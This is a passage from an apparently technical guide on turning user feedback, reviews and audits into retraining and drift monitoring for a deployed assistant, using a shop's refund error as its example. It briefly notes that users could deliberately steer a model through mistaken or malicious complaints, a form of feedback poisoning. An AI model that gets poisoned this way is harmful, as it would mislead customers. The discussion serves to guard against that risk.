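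The scoring has to reward right answers rather than penalise wrong ones. If wrong answers scored 1 and right ones 0, a new version that never gave the logged answers would have an estimated error rate of zero, and training would favour it. Scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 instead treats any answer missing from the log as wrong, which is a safer mistake. Swaminathan and Joachims get the same effect with losses from −1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst.

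The estimate can vary widely when the new version often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. If the old version offered the exchange only 1% of the time, each correct answer in the log would have a weight of 80. A log of 100 answers would contain no correct answer 37% of the time, and the estimated share of correct answers for the new version would then be 0%. With one correct answer the estimate would be 80%, and with two it would be 160%, which is impossible.

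One remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 10, the coat estimate would average 10% instead of 80%. Swaminathan and Joachims also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, to avoid versions that look good only because of a few heavily weighted examples. They tested this on classification tasks where each item could have several labels. A weak model chose the labels, and the log recorded only how many were wrong. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, the weak model got 3.4 labels wrong per item. Training with capped weights reduced this to 2.8, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.2. Ordinary training on the full correct labels reached 1.2, so corrections were still much more useful than scores. On two of the other three datasets, the penalty made less than 3% difference with the same optimiser.

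The weights are less stable for language models, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new version makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more probable, the answer's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. If it makes each token 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.006. The method is therefore easier to use for a component with few choices, such as one that routes questions to departments, than for one that writes long answers.

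It can't work for answers that had no chance of being shown. If the old version always gives its most probable answer, the log contains no ratings of the alternatives, however long it gets. Swaminathan and Joachims tested this by gradually making their logging model less random. The gains from training shrank, and eventually the trained model only reproduced the logging model's most probable choices.

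### Showing a second answer

Most users see one answer to each question. A thumbs-down on the false refund promise marks that answer as bad, but it doesn't show whether the model's next most likely answer was better. The shop could find out by generating a second answer to a random 2% of questions, or 200 a day, and asking those customers to choose between the two. If 30% of them did, the shop would gain 60 preference pairs a day. Because the shop picks the questions at random, it knows the chance that a customer saw the comparison, but not how the customers who chose differ from those who ignored the request.

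Comparing two answers mostly burdens customers, who have to read both and may see them contradict each other. If one answer falsely promises a refund on a coat and the other offers only an exchange, the customer will probably pick the refund, and the false promise will enter the training set as the better answer.

The shop could instead replace the usual answer with the second one for 2% of questions, so that each customer sees only one. Suppose the second answers are wrong 10% of the time because the model samples less likely text. This would add 12 wrong answers a day to the existing 400. In return, every alternative tried this way would have a known chance of being shown. If a question has one alternative, that answer gets a weight of at most 50 when evaluating a new version that always gives it. The alternatives must be plausible, though. Swaminathan and Joachims note that what matters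 is how well the logging model explores good answers, so showing nonsense at random would frustrate customers and provide little useful training data.

For factual questions, the shop is probably better off having staff compare the two answers. Airbnb's support staff choose between two drafts before replying, so customers never see the worse one.

### Choosing answers to review

Suppose the shop's reviewers can carefully check 200 answers a day. A random 200 will contain only about eight errors, which is a slow way to collect training examples. The shop can find more by first using a cheap model judge to flag suspicious answers. If the judge catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones, it flags 720 answers a day, a third of them actually wrong. Three ways of spending the 200 reviews would then give these results:

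| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Share wrong among reviewed | Estimate of the true error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 200 at random | 8 | 4% | Within about 2.7 points |
| 200 flagged | 67 | 33% | None |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | 35 | 17.5% | Within about 2.5 points, after weighting |

A similar approach worked well in *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables. Two AI agents read each trial, and reviewers checked the table cells on which the agents disagreed. These made up 15.6% of the cells but contained 40% of the errors. Correcting them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number at random would have raised it only to 93.0%. The remaining errors took more work to find, and reaching 98.0% accuracy required checking 63.4% of all cells.

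A model judge can miss errors that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models solved 9% to 32% more cases with user feedback. Yet model judges frequently preferred the answers written without that feedback, and they often misjudged the cases that models could not fix alone. The shop should therefore send thumbs-down answers to reviewers even when its model judge flags no error.

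Reviewers should also check some unflagged answers, or the shop will never learn what the judge misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a check on an automatic scanner, with a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. The researchers struggled to find 100 real violations, and their estimates of the scanner's catch rate remained very uncertain. The shop's estimates would also be uncertain, because the 100 unflagged answers would contain only about two errors, each representing 93 errors in the day's traffic. Finding one error instead of three would lower the estimated error rate from 5.2% to 3.3%.

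Weighting works here because the shop decides each answer's chance of review. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, uses this approach. For each configuration, it reviews 60 runs that lost marks and 20 that got full marks, and it records every run's chance of selection so that analysts can weight the results later.

Sampling by cluster means grouping questions by meaning and reviewing some from each group. If 50 customers a day ask about gift cards, a random 200 will include one such question on average, while a cluster sample could include ten. This helps find problems in rare topics, but automatic grouping leaves some questions out. In Morandi and Viswanathan's test, almost half of the questions fitted no group, and the researchers dropped them. A shop that did the same would overlook many of its most unusual questions, so it should treat the ungrouped questions as a group of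 their own.

Evidence that sampling by model uncertainty helps current language models is weak. The rationale is that a model should learn most from hard cases. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on preference pairs from their own answers. One method chose the questions on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers whose scores, as implied by the model itself, differed most. It had no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It helped one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

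In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also found that choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse for fine-tuning than choosing at random, with an average gain of 1.6 points compared with 4.6. But choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality gave gains of 12 to 13 points, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. The answers in these pairs came from 30 models, so there were large differences to find. Oh and colleagues used answers from one model at a time, which is closer to the shop's situation and may explain why selection helped less. Both tests used models rather than people to label the pairs. Random choice also did fairly well for training reward models, probably because those need varied examples.

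A model's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of error. The model may be uncertain only because it has several good ways to phrase the same answer, and it may be quite certain about the false refund promise. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a compromise that mostly samples items in proportion to their predicted chance of error but chooses 10% uniformly at random, so that every answer has some chance of review. For the shop, this would mean only 20 random answers a day, containing about one error, which is too few to measure quality.

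### Keeping the audit sample separate

The shop needs one sample to find errors for training and a separate audit sample to measure quality. The audit sample has to represent all traffic, but the training sample can be skewed in any way that improves the model. Meta also trains on a selected part of its traffic. Cursor learned from its discarded tool calls that the data a team leaves out can affect what the model learns.

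If the shop measured quality on flagged answers, it would see a 33% error rate. A judge with fewer false alarms would raise that figure even if the assistant stayed the same, and the shop might start an unnecessary retraining cycle. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently AI agents complete tasks, avoids this problem by using different samples for training and checking. It builds preference pairs only from runs that a panel of judges has passed, but it checks the panel on runs drawn at random from the full pool, because using the panel's verdicts to choose them would be circular. The panel did need checking, as the researchers had to withdraw runs from one model that had passed but behaved unreliably.

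Training on the audit sample would also make it useless as a test. In ten days, the shop could audit 2,000 answers and find about 80 errors. If it trained on those 80 corrections and then tested on the same 2,000 questions, the new version might answer nearly all of them correctly while still getting 4% of other questions wrong. The shop should assign conversations to the audit at random before anyone judges them, and keep those conversations entirely out of training, because later messages often repeat the question or reveal the answer.

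An audit of 200 answers a day withholds only eight of the 400 daily errors from training, and staff can still use those eight to correct the returns page or other documents. If engineers repeatedly choose training examples to resemble recent audit errors, they will gradually tune the system to the audit as well, so the shop should draw a new sample for each cycle. It can safely train on an old sample once it no longer uses that sample for tests.

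### Consent as a filter

Users' privacy choices also determine what the log contains. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed that one aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged that its attempts to remove personal information can miss sensitive details. A person who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

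OpenAI states that authorised staff and service providers may access users' content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats from training and, by default, all content from its business products. A training log built under these rules records mostly personal use, even though businesses use the models too.

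If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Suppose the shop had the same rule, a fifth of its traffic came from customers who had opted out, and each conversation contained one answer. If the assistant got 8% of their questions wrong and 3% of everyone else's, the overall error rate would still be 4%. The log would contain all 8,000 answers to the other customers, but only the roughly 17 that were rated out of the 2,000 answers to customers who had opted out. Almost half of those 17 would be wrong.

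An audit that also had to exclude customers who opted out would give an error rate of 3%. Weighting can't correct this, because the missing answers have no chance of entering the sample. If its privacy terms allow, the shop could compare how often the two groups complain or are refused a refund, without reading their conversations. A large difference would at least show that the audit doesn't represent all customers.

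According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also uses human review, but users have to switch the setting on. An opt-in log is likely to be smaller and less typical than an opt-out one, although neither company has published figures showing by how much. Constantin also reports that in 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that a company must tell people when it collects their data that it will share it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. An operator covered by that ruling therefore has to decide who may read its logs before collecting them.

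Removing personal details can also make the remaining conversations harder to judge. OpenAI's privacy filter can miss unusual identifiers, so an operator may want a stricter one. But if a filter deleted the branch name from the coat conversation, raters couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

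## From a judged error to an updated model

When a reviewer marks the coat answer wrong, the shop has to find out which component made the mistake, and then what the assistant should have answered, before it can train on the error. Many errors are never used for training, because nobody can trace them or because a better document would fix them more easily than retraining.

### Finding the component at fault

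Engineers can trace an error by going through the log in the order the components ran and correcting one output at a time. If the writing component answers correctly once they give it the right page, the fault was in retrieval. If it already had the right page and still promised a refund, as in the coat example, the fault was in the writing. The order matters because an early mistake can cause later ones, as when a question sent to the wrong department brings up the wrong documents.

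| What the log shows | Where the fault lies | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| No page states the rule, or the page is out of date | Document store | Write or correct the page |
| The right page exists, but retrieval missed it | Retrieval | Reword the page, then retrain retrieval |
| The answer contradicts the page that retrieval found | Writing | Change the prompt, then retrain |
| The answer depends on an order the assistant can't look up | Missing tool | Connect the order system |
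| The question fits two different rules | The question | Have the assistant ask the customer |

Few complaints lead to a usable training example. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal NVIDIA assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, and other models then rephrase the question, find documents and write the answer. In three months, employees gave 495 thumbs-down. The team traced 26 of these to routing errors, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. They also read 250 of the complaints by hand to look for bad rephrasing and found ten cases, from which they estimated about 16 among all 495. They classed the other 453 complaints, more than nine in ten, as "other errors".

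A model judge also searched for routing errors. It flagged 140 questions, but only 32 had gone to the wrong place, so 77% of its flags were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues, however, report 77% as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors.

The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples and fine-tuned a router with 8 billion parameters. It got 96% of test questions right, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Retraining made the router faster and cheaper, but the test showed no gain in accuracy. A better prompt alone had already raised the small model's accuracy from 14% to 86%.

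The team had even less data for rephrasing, only ten errors. They picked four and had a large model write 5,000 similar synthetic examples. Fine-tuning on most of these gave 77.5% accuracy on the rest, compared with 73.8% for the old model. Because the test questions were also modeled on those four errors, this result is weak evidence of accuracy on the questions employees actually ask. One of the ten errors was reading "RESS", the real estate and site services department, as "Resource Planning". A list of company abbreviations in the prompt might have fixed that without any training.

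Airbnb's support staff do much of the diagnosis while they work. They mark documents as relevant or irrelevant, and Zhao and colleagues use these as positive and negative examples for retrieval and ranking. Each label took a median of one to two minutes. When checkers compared the labels with what staff had told the customer, they found 92% agreement on the relevance of documents, compared with 44% for labels that annotators had made offline. Delay reduced agreement only for the missing-knowledge label, from 76.5% when staff recorded the gap during the conversation to 63.9% when they did so afterwards. Staff can therefore leave the other labels until they have replied to the customer.

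A language model can also do the sorting. Pioneer Agent, a system from Fastino Labs, groups a deployed model's failures and marks each group as fixable by training or as external, meaning the cause is something like the prompt, the output format or an ambiguous question. It then writes new inputs of the same kind to check whether the deployed model fails on those too (Atreja, White and colleagues, *Pioneer Agent*, 2026). The shop could do this with ten made-up customers who bought sale items at a branch. If the assistant gets nine of them right, the coat error was probably a rare slip and not a good reason to retrain.

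### Ways to get a training example

When the shop has only a thumbs-down, it can train with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method that uses single answers marked good or bad. KTO uses the same quantity r as DPO, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Training pushes r above a reference point for good answers and below it for bad ones. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The shop can therefore use every judged answer, including the right ones. But training on a bad label only makes the false promise less probable. The freed probability may go to offering the correct exchange, or to telling the customer that sale coats can't be returned at all.

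The shop could instead have the model try again several times and keep the best attempt. If the model gets the coat question right one time in five, eight attempts include at least one right answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), but a judge still has to find it. If the judge were as accurate as the shop's reviewers, it would catch 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of right ones. Of every 100 attempts, 19 right answers and 32 wrong ones would then pass, so most of the new training examples would contain the old mistake. The method is much safer for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code.

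A written comment contains more information than a label. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put each comment before the question and trained a model to produce the answer that had received that comment. When they later put a favourable comment before a new question, the model wrote the kind of answer that tends to receive such comments. Bad answers are useful for training too, because the model learns which comments go with them. On one mathematics test, the model solved 68.5% of problems after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a damning one.

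This first stage raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from training on the model's own correct attempts. Further rounds, in which the model wrote new answers and received new comments, raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning with numerical scores (38.4%). Another model wrote all the comments, and those in the style of ordinary users gave results 2.5 points below those in the style of professional reviewers. Comments that praised brevity made the answers shorter each round until the researchers filtered those comments out. Real customers would probably be a worse source than either simulated style, since they can also be wrong about the facts.

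### The coat answer in three forms

The most direct way to turn a judged error into training data is to have a reviewer write the correct answer. The input is the customer's question with the conversation and the returns page, and the target is the reviewer's text, which says that sale items bought at a branch can be exchanged but not refunded. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the tone and length of that text, so a hurried reviewer will gradually make the assistant curt. At three minutes each, correcting all 400 daily errors would take 20 hours a day, if reviewers could find them.

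A second form uses the customer's complaint as a hint. Suppose the customer writes back that the branch offered only an exchange. The model could write a new answer with this message in view, which had mixed results in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a new answer. They have the model score its old answer twice, with and without the customer's next message, and compute a signal for every token:

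signal = log( p(token | question, next message) / p(token | question) )

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the model gave "refunded" a probability of 0.8 without the complaint in its context and 0.1 with it, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less probable here. Words such as "the coat" have nearly the same probability either way, so training hardly changes their probabilities.

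Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, selected because they contained feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. A model twice the size gained only 2.6 points on AlpacaEval but lost nothing elsewhere. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged answers cut its win rate to 18.9%, probably because many of those answers came from older models and had left users dissatisfied. The training signal was near zero when a user's next message had nothing to do with the answer, but the method has no defence against a mistaken complaint. A customer who wrongly insists that the shop refunds everything could push the model towards the wrong answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately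 steer a model this way.

The third form is a preference pair, with the reviewer's text as the better answer and the false promise as the worse one. It helps if the reviewer changes only the wrong rule, so that the two answers don't also differ in length or politeness. One weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In the coat example, suppose the model offered the exchange 20% of the time and promised the refund 80% of the time before training. After training, one version offers the exchange two-thirds of the time and promises the refund one-third of the time. Another version gives these answers only 10% and 5% of the time, and gives some other answer in the remaining 85% of cases. Both have the same DPO loss, because in both the exchange is twice as probable as the refund.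 Airbnb's method counters this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better answer.

A model can also learn the wrong thing from preference pairs when people choose for several reasons at once. Zhao and colleagues found that training on drafts that staff had clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the examples in which staff had also used the draft raised both scores, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citations. For a factual error like the coat, the lightly edited correction seems the best starting point, since it can serve both as a fine-tuning target and as the preferred response in a pair.

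### Keeping a lesson from spreading

The shop wants the assistant to apply the branch rule only to sale items bought at a branch. If every new example ends in "exchange only", the assistant may start to refuse refunds to people who ordered online. Pioneer Agent therefore pairs each difficult case with a counterexample, which is a similar input with a different correct answer, such as the same coat ordered online. Counterexamples make up 25% to 35% of its training set, ordinary correct examples 40% to 60%, and older examples the rest.

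*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that splits each user message into parts and compares each part with the original request. It labels a part "Fix" if every valid answer had to meet it, "Spec" if it is a preference that a valid answer could ignore, and "Null" if it offers nothing reliable to learn. Suppose the coat customer replies that the branch offered only an exchange, asks for a shorter answer and wants to know when the branch closes. The exchange rule is a Fix, the request for brevity is a Spec and the question about closing time is Null.

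SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The first changes the default answer. It learns from the Fixes, using a version of the double scoring above with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. The second reads the question and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or gives instructions for revising it. One customer's wish for brevity therefore doesn't shorten everyone's answers. The sorting would also help with a customer who mentions only afterwards that the coat came from a branch. Not every valid answer to the original question needed the branch rule, so it shouldn't become part of the default.

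On MemoryBench, a test in which a language model simulates the users, SLIFT raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.2 to 55.9. Double scoring with the whole message reached 49.6, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO on examples built from the same logs lowered the score slightly, to 48.6 and 47.8. With another model, putting Fixes and Specs into a single adapter gave 51.1, compared with 53.2 for two adapters. The second adapter also needs training examples in which the right choice is to leave the answer alone. Without them, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

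Feedback from real users was much harder to use. Li and colleagues judged the first feedback fully usable in 97% of simulated tasks but only 50% of real users' tasks, and fewer than a fifth of the parts in real messages were Fixes. After training on real feedback, the same second model improved its win rate on held-out requests from real users by only about one point. Limiting each lesson seems sound, but most of the evidence for large gains comes from simulated users who give unusually clear feedback.

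### Bad and contradictory examples

Atreja and colleagues tested what happens when logs get steadily worse. They built seven sets of synthetic logs from public benchmarks. After a start on clean data came three rounds in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the examples were harmful, for instance because a question contained a false premise. Naive retraining used everything in the log. About 30% of the noisy failures received no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers, and about half of the harmful examples received a wrong correction. Pioneer Agent filtered out harmful examples, could try twice per round, and kept its previous version if the new one did worse. These are the results, in percent correct, for three of the seven sets:

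| Task | Naive, clean start | Naive, after three rounds | Pioneer Agent, clean start | Pioneer Agent, best version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, Qwen3-8B) | 71.6 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA, Llama 3.2-3B) | 34.0 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Science (ARC, Llama 3.2-3B) | 52.9 | 55.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

Naive retraining ended 0.9 to 6.9 points below its starting point in six of the seven sets, and 2.9 points above it in the science set. The headline claim that it "degrades by up to 43 points" refers to the final gap between the two methods on trivia, and 39.5 points of that gap existed before the first noisy round. The decline also did not follow the noise closely. In the mathematics set, accuracy dropped to 62.6% after the first round and then recovered slightly as the share of harmful examples rose.

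A second experiment is more informative because every example had a correct label, so the methods differed only in which examples they used. The untrained model solved 56.6% of a mixed set of mathematics questions. Training on all the examples, 40% of which were harmful, raised this to 64.4%. Training on only the clean examples raised it to 71.2%, and Pioneer Agent raised it to 72.2%, a difference of about six answers on the 572 test questions. Most of Pioneer Agent's advantage over training on everything therefore came from leaving out harmful examples, which a shop could do without such an elaborate system.

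Examples can also contradict one another. Shopify had this problem when training the part of Sidekick, its assistant for merchants, that turns requests into queries for groups of customers. Shopify doesn't store occupations, so the model should have declined a request for customers who are doctors, but it wrote a query that found nobody. The training logs held tens of thousands of successful queries and no refusals. Annotators supplied 602 refusals and about 600 ordinary examples, but adding these to the logs helped little, because similar requests now appeared as successes in the logs and as refusals in the annotators' set.

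Shopify then had four language models judge the examples. It accepted a changed label only if all four agreed on both the verdict and the reasoning, and dropped any example they disagreed on. This raised the pass rate to 0.798, from 0.762 with simple merging. Refusal accuracy was 86.3%, and the false positive rate was 4.6%.

Keeping only the labels on which all judges agree filters out most independent mistakes, but not shared ones. If four judges are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no label and make their mistakes independently, they will all agree on about 66% of examples, and almost none of those labels will be wrong. But suppose that 5% of examples mislead all four judges, as an outdated returns page could, and that each judge is still right 90% of the time overall. About 6% of the remaining labels would then be wrong, and no one could detect these errors from the votes alone.

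The rule also removes the hardest examples, which are often the most useful for training. Judges could easily disagree about a coat that falls under two return rules. Shopify recommends having a person review such cases. If the shop drops them without review, it will keep training on questions the assistant already handles well.

### Continuing from the last version or starting again

Once the training set is ready, the shop can train the current version further or return to the base model and train on all the examples it has collected. Restarting takes more computing. If each monthly cycle adds 4,000 corrections, the twelfth restart trains on 48,000 examples, and a year of restarts processes 312,000 in total. Training the current version further each month, on 4,000 new examples and 1,000 old ones, processes about 60,000 in a year.

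However, restarting makes mistakes easier to undo. Pioneer Agent always restarts so that the effects of training depend only on the current dataset, and returning to an earlier dataset removes the effects of a bad cycle. If the shop changes its returns policy, it can delete the outdated examples before the next restart. A model trained further from the previous version has already learned the old rule and needs new examples to override it, and any small trait from earlier rounds can grow.

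Restarting from the base model works only if the training data still covers what the model learned in earlier cycles. Pioneer Agent's standard recipe keeps just 10% to 20% of the previous training set, which seems risky for a model that has to relearn everything. In the noisy-log test, Pioneer Agent trained on all the filtered data it had accumulated, which is safer.

Airbnb continues training from the previous version and mixes old examples with new ones. It uses equal shares of each for the writing model and two new examples for every old one for ranking. Mixing raised the precision of the top eight documents by 8% on older cases and by 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new examples alone.

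With adapters, the shop can keep training the same one every month, or merge it into the model's weights and start a new one. Sheikh (2026) found in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* that this choice can matter a great deal. Sheikh trained two adapters for a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. With either adapter, the model solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained both adapters further on 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

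| Later training | Repeated solutions | Solutions seen once |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| Same adapter, everyday instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Merged, then a new adapter, same instructions | 96.2% | 95.2% |

A third version was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time, and lost nothing. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. The size of the damage is hard to predict. In a harsher test, the loss compared with the adapter trained on each solution once ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs. Merging protected only partly in that test, where the repeated version still ended at 86.4% with a new adapter.

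A team with only a few hundred good corrections may want to make many passes over them, but the usual test right after training would not show the harm. In Sheikh's main experiment, versions trained for about three passes lost at most about three points, even under harsh later training. The team could also have several correct wordings written for each correction, so that the model rarely sees the same text twice. Five further updates on mathematics solutions restored nearly all of the lost skill.

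### Forgetting and replay

Sheikh's result is an example of forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills when it is trained on something new. The standard remedy is replay, mixing older examples into the new training set. Sheikh mixed the original mathematics solutions into the later training, at only 6.25% of the data. This prevented the loss in a gentle test and cut it by 89% and 46% in two harsh ones. The shop's replay set should include ordinary right answers as well as old corrections.

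An operator who no longer has the old data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small instruction-following model to write code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They obtained replay text by giving the original model only the marker that opens a text and letting it continue. They then trained with this loss:

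total loss = loss on new examples + λ · KL(original model, new model)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it compares the two models' predictions for the next token of the replay text, and λ sets how strongly training penalises a difference. The penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The protection comes from keeping the model's predictions close to its old ones. Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but training the model to imitate that text directly caused more forgetting than using no replay.

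Operators can also limit how far the weights move, most simply by lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Marek and colleagues found that this reduced forgetting but required proportionately more updates to learn the new task, while replay allowed fast training with little forgetting. Training an adapter, such as LoRA, doesn't always reduce forgetting. In one of their tests, on a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. A tiny model that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. This may be a concern for small components, since makers often train small models far longer than large ones to keep them cheap to run.

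The source of the new answers also matters, because a correct answer in the assistant's own words, once someone has checked it, should disturb its other skills less than a reviewer's text. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did as well or better on most new tasks and caused much less forgetting, because it used on-policy data, which the model generates as it trains. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but having it write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced this substantially. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a likely explanation. With either method, the model forgot more the further its outputs on the new task moved from those of the base model.

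Replay takes training time, but it doesn't have to slow learning. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang found that replaying general text could make training on a new subject up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tries to use no more replay than necessary by adding older text when the model's loss on that text rises above its original level. This substantially reduced forgetting compared with no replay, but the loss covers only skills that the older text represents. If the shop's replay set has no questions about gift cards, the assistant could forget how to answer them without the measured loss rising.

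## Detecting that the component, or its judge, has got worse

A component's weights stay fixed between releases, but its answers can still get worse. Customers may ask different questions, the shop may change its rules, or another part of the system may break. Customers can also complain more even when the answers are as good as before.

### Four causes of more thumbs-down

Suppose customers rate 5% of the invented shop's 400 daily wrong answers, which gives 20 thumbs-down a day, and the number then rises to 30. Any of these changes could explain it:

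| What changed | Example | Wrong answers a day | Check |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The questions | After Christmas, returns questions grow from 20% to 40% of traffic | 600 | Compare error rates within each topic |
| The correct answer | The shop starts charging for postal returns, but the assistant tells 200 customers a day that they are free | 600 | Judge last month's answers by this month's rules |
| The raters | A new form leads customers to rate 7.5% of wrong answers | 400 | Audit a random sample |
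| Another part of the system | Retrieval loses several pages after an update | 600 | Rerun old questions with the old pages |

The audit should come first, because it doesn't depend on who chooses to rate. Reviewers will still find about 4% of answers wrong if only the form changed, and about 6% in the other cases.

The next step is to compare topics. Suppose the assistant gets 12% of returns questions wrong and 2% of all others. Its overall error rate is 4% when returns make up a fifth of the traffic and 6% when they make up two fifths, although it has become no worse at either kind of question. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, split such a change into two parts. Applied to topics, their formula is:

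change in error rate = Σ (average share × change in topic's error rate) + Σ (change in share × topic's average error rate)

In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.2 × 12% − 0.2 × 2% = 2 points, so the mix of questions explains the whole rise. The split accounts only for shifts between topics, and returns questions may themselves have become harder.

Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the correct output for a given input. Prior shift is a change in how common each correct label is, such as more questions belonging with the returns department. Comparing this week's questions with last month's can reveal covariate drift without any verdicts, but not concept drift if customers keep asking the same questions. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions.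 A combination of signals that needed no fraud labels detected the drift whenever the inputs changed, but missed it when only the link between inputs and fraud changed.

The shop has an advantage over a bank because it writes its own rules and knows when they change. After each edit to the returns page, reviewers can judge a set of old answers again. If only the answers about postal returns now fail, the rule change explains the difference. If answers on unrelated topics also fail, the reviewers have probably become stricter.

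Engineers can check whether the fault lies outside the writing component by rerunning it on last month's questions with the pages and prompt from the log. Its weights haven't changed, so its answers should match the old ones apart from random variation in sampling. If it does well with the old pages and badly with today's, the fault is in its inputs.

Such faults can be hard to recognise. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reported worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes around the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and a new line in the prompt limited the length of responses. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a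 broad, inconsistent decline. At first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, and internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. Engineers eventually ran a wider set of tests while removing prompt lines one at a time, and found a 3% drop from the length limit. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode in 2025, caused by three infrastructure bugs. In both cases engineers fixed or reversed the changes, which is easier if the log records the version of every prompt and setting as well as of every model.

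### A rise from 4% to 6%

If the true error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the shop's daily audit of 200 answers will contain 12 errors on average instead of 8. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate, is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 1.4 percentage points

A rise of 2 points is only about 1.4 standard errors in one day's audits. A daily alarm set at 13 or more errors would go off on 6% of ordinary days, but on only 42% of days when the error rate was 6%. A week of audits covers 1,400 answers and has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the same rise is 3.8 standard errors. A weekly alarm set at 69 or more errors would go off in about 5% of ordinary weeks and 96% of weeks when the error rate was 6%.

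This treats the normal rate of 4% as known. If the shop estimated it from a single earlier week, both rates would vary by chance, and the gap would be only about 2.7 standard errors.

It also treats errors as independent, although one missing page can cause many errors on the same day. Prati and de Faria measured the effect of dependent errors on two public datasets. On electricity data, a running error estimate had nine times the variance that independent errors would give, though real drift may have caused some of the excess. Airline data showed almost no excess. With nine times the variance, the shop's 3.8 standard errors would become 1.3. The shop should therefore measure how much its error count varies from week to week in quiet periods before it sets an alarm.

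Repeated checks cause a further problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 30 independent days, gives at least one false alarm with this probability:

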